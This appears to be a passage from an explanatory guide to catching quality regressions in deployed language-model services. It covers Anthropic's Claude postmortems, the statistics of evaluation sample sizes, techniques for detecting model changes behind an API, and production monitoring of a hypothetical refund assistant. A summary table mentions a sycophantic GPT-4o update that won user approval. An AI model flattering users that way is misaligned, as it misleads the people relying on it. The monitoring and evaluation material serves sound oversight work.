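Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and small canary releases. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For instance, a coding agent that writes a syntax error can correct it when the program fails to run and still pass the task, even though the user saw the error. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

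The postmortem does not report what the canaries measured, but the faults suggest why a small canary would have missed them. A misrouted request still produced a normal-looking reply, so a canary that counted errors would have found none. The compiler bug appeared only under particular conditions, which a small group of requests might not meet. More than three weeks after the routing error began, a different change that looked harmless made it serious.

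After users complained, privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, which made the reports hard to reconcile. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken server software more reliably. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where they could detect routing errors that would not occur in a separate test environment.

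### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic again found three causes, this time in the product around the model. Each affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline.

The earliest failure began on March 4, when Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, a setting for how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower quality at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and although they could raise the setting, most kept the default even after Anthropic made the option more visible. The company reversed the change on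 April 7.

The caching bug began on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, engineers had the program delete the old reasoning once, but a mistake in the code made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn. As the agent kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug probably also used up their allowances faster, because the servers could no longer reuse stored results.

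This bug passed human and automated code reviews, automated tests of single functions and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so tests that ran without a pause never triggered it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most of the sessions engineers tried. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

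Anthropic then gave its automated code reviewer the faulty changes and enough of the surrounding code. The reviewer found the bug when using Claude Opus 4.7 but not when using Opus 4.6. The result is promising, but Anthropic already knew which changes to submit and does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

The company added the brevity instruction on April 16 with Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

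Internal evaluations and staff use failed to catch the caching bug and the brevity instruction. The evaluations did detect a loss from the lower effort setting, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that evaluations and staff use missed all three issues, which is true only of the first two.

### Why a 3-point drop is easy to miss

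Suppose the old refund assistant solves 80% of tasks and the new one 77%. The shop tests each version on its own random set of tasks. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of tasks for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

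The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next term is the chance variation in the two results. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks. With 100 tasks per version, the shop would have about a 7% chance of detecting the 3-point drop.

#### Running both versions on the same tasks

The shop can reduce the number by running both versions on the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both versions and others hard for both, and these cancel out in the comparison. Only the tasks on which the versions differ matter. If the new version fails a share b of tasks that the old one solved, and solves a share f that the old one failed, then

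n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + f − (b − f)²) ÷ (b − f)²

This is an equivalent form of the formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. For a drop from 80% to 77%, it gives:

| Newly failed tasks | Newly solved tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4% (results unrelated) | 15.4% | about 2,900 |
| 10% | 7% | about 1,500 |
| 5% | 2% | about 600 |
| 3% | 0% | about 250 |

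In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of tasks required by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake. Several standard calculators are designed for separate samples, and adjusting their output for pairing in the obvious way gives about half the correct number. In one example, this gave 515 tasks when the comparison needed 1,028.

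The saving depends on how many results change, and a new model can change many. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran successive versions of two models ten times on each of 2,000 questions. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by only 1.6 points. More than half of the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change. Among the rest, Llama 3.1 did better on 34% and worse on 28%.

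Some results also change by chance. In Liu and Han's reruns, the median share that changed was 13%. If a prompt edit changes the results on 13% of the shop's tasks, with 8% of all tasks getting worse and 5% getting better, the shop needs about 1,100 tasks to detect the net drop of 3 percentage points.

Running each task several times and averaging the results removes much of this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models must differ by about 12 points for a clear result from separate samples, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Extra runs help a paired comparison more than a test of a single system because pairing already cancels most of the noise from differences in task difficulty, and Wang found that variation between runs is usually the larger part of the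 remaining noise.

Neither method helps if the tasks are too similar to each other. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that on DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. A team would need about nine times as many questions to make up for that.

#### Small test sets and live traffic

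Small test sets detect only large changes, even with pairing. According to *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), an exact paired test on 60 tasks can detect a change only if at least six results change, all in the same direction, a difference of 10 percentage points. It would detect a true 5-point improvement only about 8% of the time, and detecting one 80% of the time would take 157 tasks. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which can still be enough because early changes to an agent usually have large effects, but mature agents may need larger and harder test sets.

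Comparing versions on live traffic is also hard, because a customer can't make the same request to both for the first time. If each version gets 5% of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations, an A/B test needs about six days to collect 2,900 conversations per version. In a one-day canary with 500 conversations on the new version and 9,500 on the old, the success rate would have to fall by 5 or 6 percentage points for the shop to have an 80% chance of noticing. Both figures assume that the shop can tell whether each conversation succeeded.

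Anthropic does not report how many tasks were in the evaluation that showed the drop from the brevity instruction, or whether the drop was 3 percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. If it was 3% of the earlier score, a score of 80% would fall to 77.6%, and the independent comparison would need about 4,500 tasks per version. A drop in one evaluation out of many can also occur by chance. If a team runs 20 independent evaluations on an unchanged system, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop, and withdrawing a line from a prompt does little harm even if the evidence is imperfect.

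### How each fault got through

| Fault | What the checks missed | What exposed it | What the developer changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Offline evaluations had no sycophancy test, and the A/B test measured approval | Users' complaints and monitoring after release | Sycophancy evaluations, power to block a release over behaviour, an optional early test |
| Misrouted Claude requests | Benchmarks and canaries did not reveal a loss in a small share of traffic | An investigation after users' complaints | Corrected routing, continuous quality evaluations on the live service |
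| Corrupted Claude output | Release checks did not look for stray characters | The same investigation | A test for unexpected characters |
| Compiler bug | Benchmarks did not reveal an intermittent fault that a workaround had hidden | The same investigation and later reports about Opus 3 | An exact method for finding tokens, more sensitive evaluations |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | Evaluations showed a slight loss, which the company accepted | Users' complaints | A higher default, longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for such trade-offs |
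| Caching bug | Reviews, automated tests and staff use did not reproduce long-idle sessions | An investigation after users' complaints | More staff on the public version, more context for the code reviewer |
| Brevity instruction | The chosen evaluations showed no loss | Removing prompt lines one by one and running broader evaluations | Broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt |

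More tasks of the same kind might have exposed the brevity instruction, but they would have done little to catch most of the other faults. The caching bug needed a test with an hour's pause, and the sycophantic update needed a different measure. The shop could test its refund assistant with a customer who returns the next day, a request sent during the busiest hour, and a customer who is pleased with a promise that breaks the policy.

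### What postmortems cannot show

Every check in these accounts failed, but that is little evidence of how often such checks fail in general, because developers seldom publish the failures they catch before release. Suppose a company's offline evaluations stop 90 of every 100 faulty versions. The public hears about only some of the ten that get through, and the evaluations failed in each of those cases. The postmortems would look the same if the evaluations stopped only 10 of every 100.

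The GPT-4o case also can't show how often expert testers' warnings are correct. It became public because their vague impression proved right. Testers may have disliked many other versions that turned out well, but nobody would have written postmortems about those.

Figures on prevented failures are rare, but *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports one from the navigation app Waze. Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. The estimate covers ordinary software, where faults more often cause crashes or error messages that a canary can detect. It probably overstates how well canaries catch a gradual loss of quality in a language model's answers.

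Companies also choose which incidents to explain. Both of Anthropic's postmortems followed weeks of public complaints. A less visible incident may get only a brief notice, such as OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on October 27. Its first entry lists three affected services and a "potential issue", but not the cause or the checks that missed it.

A published investigation may not find everything either. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The team found several small faults rather than a single large one. These included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also evaluated every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no loss of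 performance.

Yet one regression had been in Codex since version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025. Codex was removing settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Those programs often still ran, but far more slowly, because they used whatever other libraries they found. The developer John Zachary Fitch reported the regression on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI's evaluations had covered the affected versions, but the evaluation tasks may not have depended on those settings.

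Outsiders can sometimes check a company's account. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had begun editing sooner, after less research. This broadly matches the causes Anthropic gave. Users also raised a possible cause that the postmortem does not discuss, namely that Claude Code hands some tasks to a smaller model more often than they expect. One user reported that the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal.

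The shop can avoid part of this bias by recording every faulty version, including those that never reached a customer, and which checks flagged or passed it. If testing stops at the first failed check, later checks will look less useful in the record than they are. To correct for this, the shop could occasionally run the remaining checks on a rejected version in a test environment.

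## Detecting that a model service has changed

The refund assistant can get worse even if the shop changes nothing, because the shop rents its model. The shop sends requests to an endpoint, an address where a provider runs a named model, and the provider can change what runs there. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists new weights, safety policies and serving software among the updates that providers make behind an unchanged endpoint. A provider may also quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it costs less to run. The shop can detect many such changes from outside for a few dollars a year or less, but it must then check separately whether the answers have got worse.

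### What a model name guarantees

Many providers offer dated model names so that customers can stay on a version they have tested, but a provider can still redirect a dated name to a different model. In May 2025, Google redirected requests for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May version. In its release post, quoted in the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), Google told developers that they did not need to take any action. A business that had tested only the March version would have been running an untested model under the old name.

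Answers can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without a new version number. But an upgrade to its serving software worsened some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025, according to *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, a post on Simon Willison's blog.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, measured how often the serving configuration behind a model name varies. They identified the configuration by a code that OpenAI returned with some replies. Between March and May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and a dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163. These counts don't show that the answers changed, because OpenAI has not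 explained exactly what the codes mean.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

By July 2023, many users had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse. That month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

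Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". In their view, neither version was checking for divisors, so only GPT-4's default guess had changed, not its ability. They made a similar objection to the programming test, which counted correct code as a failure if the model had added any text around it.

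In a revised version of the study, from October 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on a set of 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version recognised about 70% of the composites, so it wasn't answering "prime" every time. But Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so checking only the last digit would account for most of the 70%. The revised result is therefore still weak evidence that GPT-4 lost a mathematical ability.

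The two sides disagreed much less about the practical consequences. The June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer fell from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can break a product even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt. However, OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions with their dates, so the study shows how much versions can differ, but not that a provider secretly changed one.

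### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, look for undisclosed changes without testing any skill. Every hour, they send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of batching, so the method compares averages:

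1. It takes the latest 24 replies and the 24 before them.
2. It averages each token's log probability within each group.
3. It calculates how far each token's average has moved, ignoring the direction, and averages these differences over all tokens. The result is S.
4. It raises an alarm if S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average.

If three tokens' averages move from −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.3 and −3.6, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and S is 0.3. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The second condition prevents repeated alarms on endpoints whose probabilities always fluctuate a lot.

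Log-probability tracking can detect much smaller changes in the laboratory. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by training them slightly further, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each detection method by the probability that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeated algebra questions and 0.670 for a comparison of longer replies. The margin over the algebra questions could be due to chance, but log-probability tracking is far cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with algebra questions and $146 with longer replies.

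The team then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and 7 providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not answer.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights don't change, but each provider decides how to run its copy, so these models can be less stable than users might expect. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. If xAI, OpenAI and Azure served only closed models, as the counts suggest, the rates were about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year for open-weight models and 0.3 for closed ones. The closed-model rate is based on only three changes.

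None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm. Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded many configuration codes, which is compatible with this result because servers can differ in ways that barely affect the probabilities, and the alarm responds only to large shifts.

The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

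### B3IT: changes visible in the text alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method called B3IT for services that return only text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two next tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most probable. If d is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two tokens, and T is the temperature, the first token's share is

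1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

With an exact tie, d is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose an update raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises only from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears. If one token was already well ahead, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature.

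To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and small variations between server runs make exact ties common enough in practice, although in theory they should be extremely rare. The monitor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a fixed reference. At every later check, it sends each of the five prompts three times and measures how much the mix of answers has changed from the reference.

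On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached a detection score of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that needs only text output scored 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models changed by a single training step.

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They used up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints, or 78% if they counted models that had to write some reasoning first. The sample included only cheap endpoints, so the share may differ for the most expensive models.

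A separate monitoring trial checked 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model. At the trial's prices, hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

The trial counted a change only if the mix of answers stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more. This rule prevents false alarms from chance variation in so few samples, but it would also have missed a fault as short as the 56.5-hour one in Claude Opus 4.1.

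### The rank-based uniformity test

Both trackers compare a service with its own past, so they can't detect a quantized model that the provider has used from the start. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the service with a trusted copy of the model. The tester has to run this copy, so the test works only for open-weight models.

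For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester gets one reply from the service and 100 from the trusted copy. The copy then scores each reply by how far down its own list of likely next tokens the reply's tokens tend to rank. If the two models are the same, the service's reply should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the 101 scores, so its positions across the 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A statistical test checks whether they cluster.

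Because the prompts come from real conversations, a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test so that it could send those requests to the genuine model, whereas a repeated "x" is much easier to recognise. But the test based on conversations needs far more computing, and it is insensitive to mild quantization. Zhu and colleagues mixed replies from quantized models into genuine ones and averaged the detection rate over all possible proportions. The rate was 39% to 64% for weights stored in 4 bits and only 5% to 13% for 8 bits. A rate of 5% is no better than the test's intended false-alarm rate.

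*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words. When its researchers raised the rank test's threshold enough to tolerate these differences, the test never detected a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Their own method first adjusts for settings that affect all replies, then counts the replies that still seem to come from another model. It detected the same level of substitution 33% to 100% of the time in four main settings, with false alarms on at most 6.9% of audits of any honest endpoint. However, it never detected one substitute model under ordinary user settings.

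### False alarms and delay

A monitor that checks every hour runs 8,760 checks a year, and each one can raise a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, for tests repeated within a single reply, that a false-alarm rate of 1% per step means one false alarm per 100 steps on average. At that rate, hourly checks would raise a false alarm about every four days.

The shop could instead wait for several positive tests in a row. Suppose each hourly test uses fresh samples and has a 1% chance of a false positive, a 50% chance of detecting a large change and a 10% chance of detecting a small one. The average times are:

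| Alarm after | Time to a false alarm | Delay for a large change | Delay for a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 100 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Two in a row | 10,100 hours (14 months) | 6 hours | 110 hours |
| Three in a row | 115 years | 14 hours | 1,110 hours (46 days) |

Requiring two in a row is sensible. Waiting for a third almost eliminates false alarms, but a small change would affect customers for over six weeks before anyone noticed. These figures do not apply to log-probability tracking with overlapping windows, because consecutive hourly comparisons share most of their samples and so tend to be wrong at the same time.

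*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this trade-off for the related problem of detecting changes in an automated grader. The grader repeatedly scored answers that people had already marked. A common test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A stricter test reduced this to 8%, but detected a real switch to another Gemini model in only 8% of runs. Li's method, which accumulates evidence from all the scores so far, raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged runs. It detected the switch in 97% of runs, and in 83% on a second set of answers.

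If a change isn't detected soon, it may never be detected. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that a comparison between two moving windows stops showing a difference once both contain only data from after the change. If each window holds 24 hourly replies, this happens after two days. The shop can avoid this by also comparing new replies with a fixed set from the day it tested its assistant.

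### What an alarm leaves open

A detected change may be harmless. On one endpoint that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored, the token text changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Zhu and colleagues found that a rival test always flagged one provider because its replies lacked a space at the beginning. An update that improves the refund assistant could also set off an alarm.

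The shop therefore has to rerun its offline evaluation after an alarm. *PRISM* (2026), a system for testing customer-service prompts, instead reruns its full test suite every day. Daily testing can reveal lost quality directly, but it costs more. DailyBench, a public project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheaper monitor can show when the full tests are worth running.

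A model service may have changed even if a monitor raises no alarm. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending 24 requests a day would have reached the wrong servers about once every five days, and one odd reply barely changes an average over 24 replies. A monitor that checks only the first token of each reply can also miss a change that only makes replies shorter.

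These monitors also can't detect a fault in the harness, because they send their prompts straight to the model. For example, the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning would not have changed the reply to "x". Last year's refund policy in the shop's document store would not change it either. The shop can find the old policy only by checking its documents or the answers customers receive.

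## Monitoring quality in production

To catch faults such as an outdated refund policy, the shop has to watch how its assistant handles real requests. Production monitoring means collecting data from a system while people use it, checking the data for signs of failure and acting on the results. Naveed and colleagues' November 2026 review of 94 sources divides this work into six stages: defining what counts as a problem, recording data, detecting possible problems, notifying someone, finding the cause and responding.

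### One request from log to test

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle writes to the shop on a Tuesday morning. The harness gives her request an identification number and attaches it to every record the request produces, so that an engineer can later put the records back together. Naveed and colleagues sort the parts of a system into five layers, each of which leaves different evidence:

| Layer | What the shop records | A fault the record can reveal |
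|---|---|---|
| Input preparation | The policy document retrieved and its date, and any gaps in the order record | Last year's policy |
| Model | Model name, prompt version, context, reply and number of tokens | A promise that the policy forbids |
| Agent | Every tool call in order, with its inputs and result | Payment before the identity check |
| Servers | Waiting times, errors and load | A slow payment service |
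| Application and business | The refund in the database, later messages and corrections by staff | Money in the wrong account |

The record of a tool call should show more than success or failure. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) adds a third status, "partial", for a reply that has the right format but lacks some of the data. In one example, a customer-profile service began to time out, and the system filled the gaps with stored or default values. It then wrongly approved some requests, while its logs showed no failures.

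#### Choosing conversations to grade

Simple code can check every conversation for problems such as refunds to the wrong account or above the 100-dollar limit. Automated graders cost more and human readers much more, so they are used on only a sample. Naveed and colleagues recommend sampling both flagged and unflagged conversations, with priority for uncertain cases, high-risk decisions and cases where monitors disagree. Without the unflagged conversations, the shop can't learn what its monitors miss.

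Suppose the monitors flag 400 of the day's 10,000 conversations. Staff read 100 of the flagged ones, chosen at random, and find 30 failures. They also read 100 random unflagged ones and find one failure. To estimate the total for the day, the shop has to weight each result by the size of its group:

0.30 × 400 + 0.01 × 9,600 = 120 + 96 = 216 failures, or about 2.2%

Without the weights, 31 failures in 200 conversations would look like a failure rate of 15.5%. The estimate also suggests that the monitors missed almost half of the failures, but that share is very uncertain. One failure in 100 unflagged conversations is compatible with anywhere from about 2 to 520 failures among all 9,600, so the shop needs to read many more of them before it relies on the figure.

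#### Raising an alarm

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an alert from Microsoft that reports a serious incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail over 60 minutes. The alert names the service, links to a troubleshooting guide and counts the failures by type. The engineers identified the cause from one of the listed errors, which showed that an application's secret keys had expired.

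Lowering the limit or shortening the period makes a rule like this more sensitive, but it also causes more false alarms. The shop has about 417 conversations an hour. If 2% of them normally run into a tool error and the shop applies Microsoft's rule once an hour, chance alone will cause a false alarm about every eight days. If it checks every 15 minutes, using only the conversations since the last check, it will get five or six false alarms a day, because the error rate varies more when there are fewer conversations.

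An alarm based on error rates can't detect a polite reply that states the wrong policy. To catch such replies, the shop can set limits on the shares of conversations that the grader flags, refunds that staff correct and tool replies that are partial. Some events, such as a refund to an account that didn't place the order, justify an alarm after a single case. Badly chosen limits were a problem in 15 of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed. Engineers who get too many false or repeated alarms stop taking them seriously.

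#### Investigating and writing the test

The engineer on call first decides whether to limit the damage, for example by pausing the refund tool or returning to the previous version. They then use the identification number to trace the request through the layers, and someone who knows the policy checks whether the reply was wrong. The reviewed sources mention finding the faulty component as a problem most often, in 31 cases, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills, in 30. The shop should therefore decide in advance who looks after each monitor, who investigates its alarms and who may stop the assistant.

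A confirmed failure can become a new offline test in five steps:

1. An engineer replaces the customer's personal details with invented ones.
2. The engineer restores the orders, documents and tool replies as they were at the time.
3. Someone who knows the policy writes down the correct result.
4. The team runs the faulty version to make sure that the test reproduces the failure.
5. After the repair, the team runs the test again and keeps it for every later version.

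The last two steps need repeated runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs in one run out of ten, the team needs 29 runs. A collection of such tests helps prevent old failures from coming back, but its pass rate doesn't estimate the success rate with customers, because the team chose tasks that had already gone wrong.

### Six kinds of monitoring and their obstacles

The kettle example is mostly about whether the assistant does its job. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, distinguish six categories of monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with developers, government agencies, researchers and companies that use AI. For the refund assistant, the categories might lead to these questions:

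| Category | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still refund the right amounts? |
| Operational | Do replies arrive on time during the holidays? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand what the assistant has promised? |
| Security | Can someone trick it into paying a refund? |
| Compliance | Do its decisions and records comply with the law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it fail some groups of customers more often than others? |

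Workshop participants named obstacles in every category. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others pointed to the lack of trusted standards, the cost of monitoring long agent tasks, the shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of combining logs from many separate systems. Suppliers also add AI features faster than their customers can arrange to monitor them. Some organizations don't know which AI services their employees use through personal accounts, and some have no plan for what to do when a monitor finds something odd.

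A more basic obstacle is that the correct answer often arrives late or never. The shop may learn weeks later that a refund went to the wrong person. Sometimes the shop's own response removes the evidence. If a monitor blocks every doubtful refund, nobody finds out how many were correct, so the shop can't tell whether the monitor is too strict.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people interact with these systems. Their evidence is notes on what invited participants chose to mention, which can reveal obstacles but not how common they are.

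### Complaints and corrections

Customers notice some failures that automated monitors miss. The clearest signs are complaints, and refunds that staff later reverse. Less direct signs include customers writing "no, the other order", asking to speak to a person, or contacting a shop again about the same parcel.

The shop should count each complaint under the date of the original conversation. A customer who expects her money on the 3rd may not complain until the 17th, and by then the shop may have released another version of the assistant. Counting by arrival date would lead the shop to blame the new version for the old version's mistake. A fairer measure is the number of customers per 1,000 conversations who complain within, say, 14 days of the conversation. The drawback is that a new version has no complete figure for its first two weeks.

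Voluntary ratings are even harder to interpret, because the customers who give them are not typical. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose the assistant fails 5% of customers, and 20% of those leave a rating, compared with 2% of the others. From 10,000 conversations, the shop gets 100 ratings from customers the assistant failed and 190 from the rest. If all of the first group are negative and all of the second positive, then

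100 ÷ (100 + 190) ≈ 34%

of the ratings are negative, almost seven times the true failure rate. If a more visible complaint button raises the response among dissatisfied customers to 30%, the negative share rises to 44%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

Ratings can also be too favourable, since a customer may believe a false promise. Other customers never report a problem because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. Complaints are a good source of failures to investigate, but the shop needs a random sample of conversations to estimate how often the assistant fails.

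### Privacy limits on reading conversations

A random sample also raises a privacy problem, because refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes details of an illness or a family dispute. Rao and colleagues cite work on two common restrictions on sharing activity logs. The law may forbid a company to share personal data without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing altogether. Removing names doesn't always protect people, since the times and details of their actions can still identify them. Privacy rules can also slow urgent investigations, as they did during Anthropic's server faults in 2025.

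Showing staff only summaries of conversations protects users' privacy better than showing them the full text, but it leaves out details that an investigator may need. Clio, a tool from Anthropic, takes this approach by reporting patterns across many conversations. It can't determine with certainty what a user intended.

The shop would face the same trade-off if it replaced every customer's name with a random code before anyone read the conversation. Readers could still judge whether the assistant explained the policy correctly, but they couldn't see that it had confused two customers with similar names. The shop can catch that mistake with a program that compares account numbers inside its own systems, without anyone reading the conversations. It should also check where its monitoring tools send conversations, because many run on an outside company's servers, and sharing the conversations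 that way can break the shop's own privacy policy.

Another option is to read only the conversations of customers who have agreed to it. This is simple and respectful, but customers who agree may differ from those who don't. People with sensitive requests may be more likely to refuse, so failures on those requests would be rarer in the sample than in overall use.

### Incidents at Microsoft

Chen and colleagues examined how Microsoft detects and resolves faults in its generative AI services, which include Azure OpenAI and Copilot. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. An incident is a fault or disruption that a person or an automated monitor has entered in the company's tracking system.

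| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigation | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as the others, though Microsoft does not disclose the length of the time unit it used. They were also almost three times as likely to be detected by a person. The true gap in monitoring is probably larger, because the tracking system contains only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed.

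#### Why people found so many

Chen and colleagues first point to the age of the services. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview. New services often have few monitors, so this explanation is plausible, but the figure counts services, while the 38.3% counts incidents. Suppose incidents were divided in the same proportion as services, and people detected only 13.7% of those in the finished generative AI services, as in other services. To reach 38.3% overall, people would have had to detect

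(38.3 − 0.541 × 13.7) ÷ 0.459 ≈ 67%

of the incidents in unfinished services. Immaturity could therefore explain the whole gap only if monitors missed most incidents in those services, or if the unfinished services had far more than their share of incidents.

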